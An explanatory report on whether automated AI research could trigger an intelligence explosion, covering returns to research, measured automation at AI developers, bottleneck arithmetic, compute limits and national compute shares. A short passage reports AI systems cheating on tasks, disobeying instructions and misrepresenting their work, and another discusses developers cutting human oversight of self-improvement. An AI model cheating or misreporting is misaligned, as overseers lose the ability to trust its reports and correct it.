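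Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes correcting the model by adding "parallelization technology", meaning whatever allows people or machines to divide up work and combine the results. Progress is then limited by whichever is scarcer, research labour or this technology. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test changes in sequence. Likewise, some computations in an AI training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

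If the technology improves at least as fast as labour grows, the usual conclusion about r holds. If it improves more slowly than labour but faster than AI software, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

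Nobody knows which case applies to AI. Automated researchers can share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell thinks that replacing people with machines could produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. Each automated researcher might also become more talented, which would help even if adding more of them did not. But copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, so a hundred brilliant but identical researchers may contribute less than two different ones. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period to see when adding agents stops helping.

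### The time round the loop

Even a perfectly coordinated workforce has to wait for results. Chan and colleagues note that training the most advanced models can take three months or more. In the worked example, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. If each doubling needed its own three-month training run, progress would fall behind the example's curve before the end of the first year.

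The philosopher Toby Ord studies this delay in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. The usual equation hides this delay because it treats improvement as continuous. If each round must take at least some minimum time, software can complete only finitely many rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the equation's runaway to infinity cannot happen.

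This does not rule out acceleration, because each round could still bring a larger proportional gain than the last. A three-month training run might at first double the quality of software and later multiply it by ten. Ord thinks it plausible that each round would instead bring roughly the same proportional gain. Growth would then accelerate while AI was replacing slow human steps and shortening the generation time. Once the generation time reached its minimum, progress would continue at a constant, much faster exponential rate before eventually leveling off. On this path, premise 2 is true for a limited period.

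Developers could also shorten the training runs. Eth and Davidson imagine a developer that improves training efficiency 30-fold, then uses the gain to cut its runs to a third of their length and train models with ten times as much effective compute. It could also keep improving an existing model, which takes less time than training a new one. In both cases, efficiency used to finish sooner is not available for making the model better. When Forethought added this tradeoff to its simulation, its broad conclusions stayed the same.

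### How far software can improve

Software improvements must eventually reach a limit, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Forethought estimates how far away that limit is by comparing AI with people. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 basic computations, while training the first fully automated researcher might take 10^28, so AI could become about 10,000 times as efficient by matching the brain. Forethought then guesses how much a system with more relevant data and no biological constraints could surpass the brain. In total, it expects room for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement. Forethought acknowledges that much of this is guesswork, and the gains would be far larger than any researchers have measured so far.

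The nine doublings in the worked example amount to less than three orders of magnitude, well short of the lowest estimate. But the limit could slow progress long before software reached it. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.39 and the limit is six orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 between the fifth and sixth doublings, and progress starts to slow. If the limit is 16 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates for more than 14 doublings.

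### How much progress in a year

Forethought ran a simulation many times with compute held fixed, each time drawing the initial jump, r and the distance to the limit from its ranges for them. AI made at least three years of progress within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years of progress in 18%. Within four months, it made at least three years of progress in 41% of runs and at least ten in 12%. "Years of progress" here means progress at recent rates from software and compute together. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to each, so software alone has to make six years of progress at its own recent rate to produce three years of overall progress.

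These percentages measure how often the result occurs under Forethought's assumptions, and Forethought advises readers to trust at most one significant figure. In the median case, most of the extra speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. With r at 1.2 and Forethought's other median values, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the previous one, so acceleration adds little in the first few rounds. Readers could therefore accept much of the forecast even if they doubt the estimate of r, but they would have to reject most of it if they doubt the eightfold jump.

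Progress could also be fast for a while even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which they compare to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems from software, better hardware and higher spending combined. The leader's progress would slow from month to month, but a rival that started a year later would still begin about five doublings behind.

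## How much of AI research is automated now, and does the last part matter most?

The growth model starts on the day AI takes over all of the research. No developer has reached that point, but some now publish figures on how close they are. These figures measure finished work, lines of code, how long AI systems run, or how fast models improve.

### How much of the work AI does

The share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes by itself, while people supervise at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is Anthropic's strictest figure for automation, and Chan and colleagues cite it from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic measured itself, but it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor figures of this kind.

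AI's share of the code is much higher. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote a few percent of the code that the company approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, Tom's Hardware reported. If an engineer who used to merge 100 lines now merged 800, and Claude wrote 80% of them, the engineer would still have written 160. Engineers probably write far less than that by hand, but most of Claude's code must be code that nobody would have written before.

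Writing code is only part of AI research. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement by taking difficult points in real research sessions and asking whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People are more likely to choose badly at difficult points, so the test may overstate how well Claude's judgement compares with theirs.

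OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. Until June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth use more than $7,000 worth. These figures measure effort, however, so eight hours that an agent spends on a failed experiment still count as a full workday.

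OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at what researchers asked of them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did more of every kind of research work in August than in January, including monitoring training runs and solving technical problems, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

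Based on these measurements, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### How fast models are improving

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. Public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and they now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If this pace continued, they would reach a working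 month, or about 170 hours, in under ten months. However, a model with that time horizon would still fail half of its month-long projects, and someone would need to identify the failures, often without an answer to check against, since much of research has none.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic instead looks at whether the company's models are improving faster than they used to. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5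 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. This could mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR settled on "around twice", and would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far they apply to messier work.

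METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic did not allow much of the evidence behind these judgements to be published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's public models alone could still suggest a single jump, with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

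### Anthropic's statement about its threshold

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company reached that conclusion. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the disclosure, it had published a safety document on Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model. In it, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold and did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff.

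The two statements are compatible because the threshold also covers expected progress. This is sensible, since benchmark scores show faster progress only after research has sped up. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might recognise an acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it said this had already happened. Its August report had put the acceleration below a factor of two, but METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version.

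Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its statement is therefore an informed forecast that outsiders cannot check. The forecast is also about speed, so it could be right even if Anthropic still needs all of its senior researchers.

### What AI still fails at

Chan and colleagues list several weaknesses. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. AI systems can also do well on a benchmark without making anyone more productive, since many pieces of code that pass its tests would not be good enough for a real project to accept.

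The gap most relevant to full automation is in model training, where METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts without human help. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

AI does best where a computer can score the result. In one recurring Anthropic test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. AI is also getting better at less clearly specified work. Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer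 review at a workshop of a leading conference. So AI can carry out every step of a small project, but it is much less reliable at deciding which large projects deserve months of compute, and at reporting honestly how they went.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose that AI does a share s of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole job then takes 1 − s of the time it used to take, so the speed-up is:

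1 / (1 − s)

If the automated share of research, s, is 26%, research goes 1.35 times as fast, and at 80% it goes 5 times as fast. Nearly all of the gain comes at the end, with the step from 98% to 99% taking research from 50 times to 100 times its original speed.

At 100% the formula gives an infinite speed, because it assumes that AI's part takes no time. If AI instead works k times as fast as people, the speed-up is:

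1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Forethought's ASARA has 30 AI systems per researcher, each working at 30 times human speed. That makes k 30 if the systems cannot divide up a task and 900 if they can divide it perfectly.

| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time | If AI is 30 times as fast | If AI is 900 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 80% | 5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
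| 95% | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| 99% | 100 | 23 | 90 |
| 100% | No limit | 30 | 900 |

How much the last 1% matters therefore depends on how fast AI does the other 99%. If AI is 30 times as fast as people, automating the last 1% raises the overall speed-up only from about 23 times to 30. If AI is 900 times as fast, people spend nine times as long on their 1% as AI spends on everything else, so automating it raises the overall speed-up from about 90 times to 900.

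These figures are speed-ups of research labour, and progress speeds up by much less. Forethought's median estimate is that 900 times as much labour makes software progress eight times as fast. If progress rises with a fixed power of labour, 90 times as much would make it about four times as fast. Automating the last 1% would then about double the pace of software progress, which is a large change but hardly a transformative one.

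### Why the formula is only a rough guide

The formula uses shares of working time, but developers mostly publish shares of output. If coding took up a quarter of a researcher's week and AI now did 80% of the coding, s would be 20% and the speed-up would be 1.25. An earlier staff survey by Anthropic found that 27% of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Such tasks add to AI's share of output without saving anyone time.

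When AI takes over the coding, engineers can help with the remaining work, which may then take less time than before, but they may lack the skills for it. A laboratory with hundreds of spare programmers may still have only a few people whose judgement it trusts on a major training run. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. The formula also leaves out the new work of checking what AI has done.

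On the other hand, AI speeds up work that it cannot finish alone. Leaving this out may be the formula's largest error at present, because 26% automation would make research only 1.35 times as fast, and METR's findings suggest a far larger speedup. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

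Cotra notes that AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. To double the overall pace through software alone, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers need compute for their experiments too, and if compute and labour matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months the requirement rises to perhaps ten times the labour.

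Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. But in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and wording of a similar staff survey, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough to double overall progress. Anthropic had earlier suggested that the requirement was about ten times the gain it was then seeing, which Redwood interprets as about 40 times.

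If Cotra's tenfold estimate is right and AI does 26% of the work instantly, it must also make staff about seven times as fast at the other 74%. That seems high when they still have to step in so often. Either AI helps with supervised work much more than we would expect from the 26%, or less of the doubling is due to AI than METR thinks.

### Acceleration before full automation

METR's review of the February report criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. Such an acceleration might not sustain itself, and economists have since tried to work out when AI's improvements to AI would keep the pace rising.

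The condition Cunningham and colleagues set for partly automated research is a 15% gain in R&D productivity for each point on their capability index, compared with a recent 9%. Because the condition depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, it could hold with AI doing 60% of the work and fail with AI doing 90%. Chan and colleagues read the estimate as showing that newer systems are probably approaching the level needed for an explosion. Better estimates would require developers to disclose how they divide R&D spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers.

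*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) considers software and hardware together. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, an explosion is possible in principle even while some tasks remain hard to automate, if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware research. The hard tasks are still a bottleneck, but they make up a shrinking share of the work. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will slow the rest of the research.

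The formula shows why the speed of automation matters so much. If the share of work that needs people halves every time software doubles in quality, research labour doubles each time too, just as it would under full automation, even though AI never does quite all of the work. With the r of 1.39 from the earlier worked example, a slower decline would be enough. Progress would keep accelerating as long as each doubling of software quality cut the human share by at least 39% and AI's own part took almost no time.

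This kind of acceleration could occur even if r were below 1. With an r of 0.8, progress would slow after full automation. But if each doubling of software cut the human share of the work by 60%, progress would accelerate before that point. The fastest acceleration could therefore come before full automation and end once no human work was left to automate.

Anthropic's figures allow a crude comparison. The share of its work that AI did not complete alone fell from 99% in March to 74% in August, a cut of about a quarter in five months. At the worked example's 4.5 months per doubling, software would have doubled slightly more than once in that time, so the cut per doubling was about 23%, or less if software was improving faster. That is below 39%, much as Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is below their 15%. The comparison may understate the feedback because it ignores the help that AI gives with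 supervised work. The share of work that AI completes alone is also rising quickly. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year.

### Sharp line, steep stretch or arbitrary point

AI research speeds up well before it is fully automated, and it speeds up most as the last tenth or so of the work is automated. A company that has automated 99% of its research is far more like one at 100% than like one at 80%. If the leader is at 99% and its closest rival is at 95%, the leader's research labour could be two to five times as productive as the rival's, even though neither has fully automated its research.

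Full automation would be close to a sharp threshold in one situation, where AI does its part of the work extremely fast and human work is the bottleneck. Below 100% automation, the speed at which people do their part limits the speed of research. At 100% that limit disappears, and a developer can add research labour by running more AI systems or more efficient ones. A developer that reached this point with ASARA's 900-fold workforce would notice research speeding up at once.

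Developers may be able to get around the last human tasks before AI can do them well. If AI is poor at judging which of ten experiments is worth running, a laboratory with enough compute can run all ten. Developers may also keep people involved deliberately. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If oversight took 5% of the time the research used to take, labour could speed up by at most a factor of 20, however good the AI became. For a rival that cut its oversight to 1%, the limit would be a factor of 100.

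## Would limited computing power stop the acceleration, and whom would it favour?

An automated laboratory could run as many copies of its AI researchers as its chips allowed, but those copies would also need chips for their experiments. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and roughly half of its compute that year went to R&D. If 3,000 researchers (an invented figure) shared that half equally, each would have about 290 chips. If the researchers were instead two million AI systems (the low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate), each would have less than half a chip.

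Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether an idea will improve a model, so they need chips to train models with and without the change and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues list the compute for these experiments as one possible bottleneck. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. An explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations, and that share would be lower if a shortage of compute for experiments also held research back.

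### How well researchers can replace chips

More researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips by designing better experiments and dropping bad ideas sooner. Economists measure how far such replacement can go with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, combines compute and labour into a single amount of research effort:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

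F is research effort, K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose compute and labour start at 1 with equal weights, and automation then multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.7, the inner exponent is about −0.43, and 1,000 to that power is 0.052. The average of 0.052 and 1 is 0.526. Raising this to the outer exponent of −2.33 gives 4.5, so a thousand times as much labour produces only 4.5 times as much research effort.

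| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | About 250,000 | None |

If σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort however many researchers there are. There is no ceiling if σ is above 1, because compute and labour are then substitutes. The rows differ little when labour grows tenfold, so we can learn little from present experience with AI assistants about which row is right.

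Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive how the conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware depend on σ. If σ is above 1, r (the returns to research effort) must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because labour grows but compute does not. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a constant number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

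### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company buys the mix of compute and staff that produces its research most cheaply. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, such a company buys more compute per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds. If a 1% fall in the relative price of compute leads the company to use 2% more of it per employee, σ is 2.

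Over this period compute became far cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as we would expect if compute can easily replace labour. The estimated σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, limited compute would not prevent an explosion.

In another version of the analysis, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its leading models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages because leading models keep getting larger. But companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if extra staff could not replace them. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically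 indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more researchers would add nothing unless they also got more near-frontier experiments.

The two versions differ because they make different assumptions about whether useful experiments must grow in step with the leading models. If they must, more efficient algorithms do not relieve the shortage, because they increase what a given amount of compute can do in experiments and in training by the same proportion. Learning from experiments a thousandth the size of a full training run also helps little if that fraction stays the same. Automated researchers would have to keep shrinking the fraction by getting better at predicting how large models behave from relatively smaller ones.

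Neither estimate is strong, as there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would do no harm if the true fraction was constant, but the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong if it changed over time, because the assumption effectively holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

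The high estimate is also fragile, dropping from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but 0.89 is below 1, so there would now be a ceiling on research effort. With equal weights, that ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting level, so it might not matter for a long time. They also note that if the raw-compute version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, which is a reason to doubt that version.

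### Whether useful experiments have to grow

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at how much compute researchers used to develop 36 techniques for pretraining two open-weight language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the main stage of training a language model. About half of the techniques could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. The researchers who invented the transformer used one machine with eight older chips.

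A quarter of the techniques took negligible compute, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and so can be tested without a full training run. Among the rest, the compute used per technique grew about 2.5-fold a year. This growth seems to support the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, though researchers may have used more compute partly because they had more.

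Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each technique, leaving out failed ideas and later tests in larger models. Inventing a technique may therefore take few chips even if testing whether it works in a leading model takes many. Small tests can also mislead. A laboratory that ran only small tests might have undervalued the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

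Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think an explosion on fixed hardware is probably impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they see no clear evidence that experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve their methods for doing so.

### The argument from other industries

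Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, researchers at Epoch AI took a figure from elsewhere. A 2014 study had found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that even this would make a software-driven explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson quotes and answers them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). By his reconstruction, an elasticity of about 0.7 would limit software progress to roughly six times its present speed, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. (The table gives five because he rounds the exponent.)

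Davidson thinks the manufacturing figure is a poor guide. In the studies behind such figures, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands. The studies also count workers without allowing for their becoming cleverer or thinking faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, which alone would reach the sixfold limit.

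Davidson also expects a laboratory to reorganise its work around whatever it has in abundance. Economists tend to find higher elasticities of substitution between labour and machines over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix. Fast AI researchers might invent such methods in days or weeks. They could stop unpromising experiments early, make every layer of the software more efficient, or concentrate on kinds of progress that need few large experiments. He therefore thinks it implausible that progress would be limited to less than ten times its present speed.

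He answers the frontier-experiments objection with historical evidence. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier. Yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, because extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments if σ were that low. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, since the number of researchers was growing and could have offset some of the loss.

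Epoch AI also has historical grounds for caution. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, and its *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that researchers may need better hardware to explore more complex algorithms.

Davidson's best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1. At those values, according to the table, a thousand times as much labour would raise research effort 10 to 32 times, and the ceiling would matter much more with a million times as much labour. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The Epoch AI essayist gave about 15% for a similar event, so the two sides disagree less about the probability than their arguments suggest.

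Even if full automation made progress only five times as fast, which is the pessimistic figure, a four-month lead would amount to 20 months of progress at the old pace.

### Correcting r for fixed compute

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also calculated how fixed compute would change their central estimates of r, which were between 1.2 and 1.9. They used the intermediate case, in which σ is 1. They guessed that a leading developer spends about two-thirds of its research budget on compute and, assuming competitive markets, used that share as compute's contribution to research effort. If only the remaining third can grow, r is divided by three. Their estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, so progress would slow down after full automation.

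Forethought corrected its own estimate of r for the same problem, but lowered it only from 4 to 3. The size of this correction matters more here than most of the disagreements about the original data.

Dividing by three assumes that better software adds research labour but does not let a laboratory run more useful experiments. But if software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. The production function alone does not capture this, because it describes how inputs combine at one moment, and an explosion depends on how accumulated improvements change those inputs.

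A fuller model lets software improve both. Suppose that each doubling of software quality multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^a and effective research labour by 2^b. If compute contributes two-thirds of research effort, progress accelerates when:

r × (2a + b) / 3 > 1

Ho and Whitfill's correction is the case where a is 0 and b is 1, so r has to exceed 3. If experiments double along with labour, a and b are both 1, and r only has to exceed 1 again. The elasticity of substitution then no longer matters, because neither input becomes scarce relative to the other.

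With an r of 1.39, as in the earlier worked example, a doubling of software quality that also doubled research labour would have to allow roughly 50% more useful experiments for the acceleration to continue. If the doubling allowed no more experiments, it would have to make research labour about 4.5 times as effective. That is conceivable if better software makes researchers cleverer as well as more numerous, but nobody has measured either effect in an automated laboratory.

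A developer could run more experiments for a while by making models of a fixed ability use less computing power and delaying the training of more capable ones. This would enlarge its automated workforce without requiring ever larger experiments. The approach would eventually stop working if the hardest research problems required more capable models.

### Why a follower with more chips could overtake

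Any number of laboratories can use the same idea at once, but a chip can run only one company's experiment at a time. A follower that learns the leader's methods still has to find its own compute, and a leader cannot copy a follower's data centres.

The more tightly compute limits research, the less a company gains from automating first and the more it gains from having chips. Suppose a leader has fully automated its research and has 1,000 times its original research labour, on the same chips. A rival has ten times the leader's original labour and three times the leader's compute. If σ is 0.7, the rival does slightly more research than the leader (5.1 against 4.5, in the units of the table). If σ is 1, the leader does almost six times as much as the rival, and if σ is 2, it does more than 40 times as much.

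Differences of this size already exist. Epoch AI estimates how much compute, in H100-equivalents, five American developers used at the end of 2025. This unit compares chips by how many basic calculations they can perform per second (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
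| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have more compute than the other. These totals also include the compute that serves customers, so they don't show which company has the most for research. They are nearly a year old, and compute can grow quickly in this industry. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in two years. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

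If software raises the value of every chip equally, a fast software loop could soon outweigh these differences in compute. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in the earlier example, SpaceXAI would need a software lead of about seven months to make up for having roughly a third of OpenAI's compute. If automation made its software progress eight times as fast, SpaceXAI could make that much progress in less than a month. But if experiments have to grow with the leading models to stay useful, better software would not make up for the missing chips in this way.

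A follower could also find more compute quickly. OpenAI, for example, could nearly double its R&D compute by taking chips away from its customers, though it would lose the income they bring. Much of the world's compute is also outside the leading laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and all five developers together probably used less than half.

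Much of the rest belongs to a few cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from such companies. Google supplies Anthropic and also owns DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main rivals. If Anthropic automated its research first, Google could keep its new chips for DeepMind, if its contracts allowed, which would reduce the advantage Anthropic gained from sole possession of the best software.

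### The United States and China

The gap between states is larger than the gap between American companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share was falling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a broader count that includes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese users access through the cloud. It puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

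In total, that supply would exceed what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but it is split among many Chinese companies. If the Chinese government pooled it, China could compete with a single American company on compute, but it would be far behind if the United States pooled its compute too.

American export controls make it hard for China to close the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggling offsets some of this shortfall. Trade data are consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

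Barnett thinks export controls are unlikely to stop rival states from inventing algorithms as quickly as they otherwise would, because those states already have enough hardware for most of the necessary experiments. A Chinese laboratory might therefore discover the same techniques as an American one but still be unable to run a comparable automated workforce. If compute severely limits research, export controls strengthen the American position whichever country automates first.

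### When software is not enough

If fixed hardware stops the acceleration, AI could still speed up its own progress by improving the supply of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. In an AI-technology explosion, AI improves software and the design of chips and chip-making equipment. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build the factories, produce the chips and extract the raw materials.

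| Type of explosion | Longest main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms |
| AI-technology | Bringing new designs into production and making the chips: many months | About 75% | The same owners, with influence from chip suppliers |
| Full-stack | Building new chip factories: years | About 90% | Chip and algorithm owners, chip suppliers and much of heavy industry |

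The chances rise down the table because each type adds a feedback loop. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The possible gains also rise, as Forethought thinks software could improve effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, better chip technology by another 6, and more chip production by another 5 without using energy from space.

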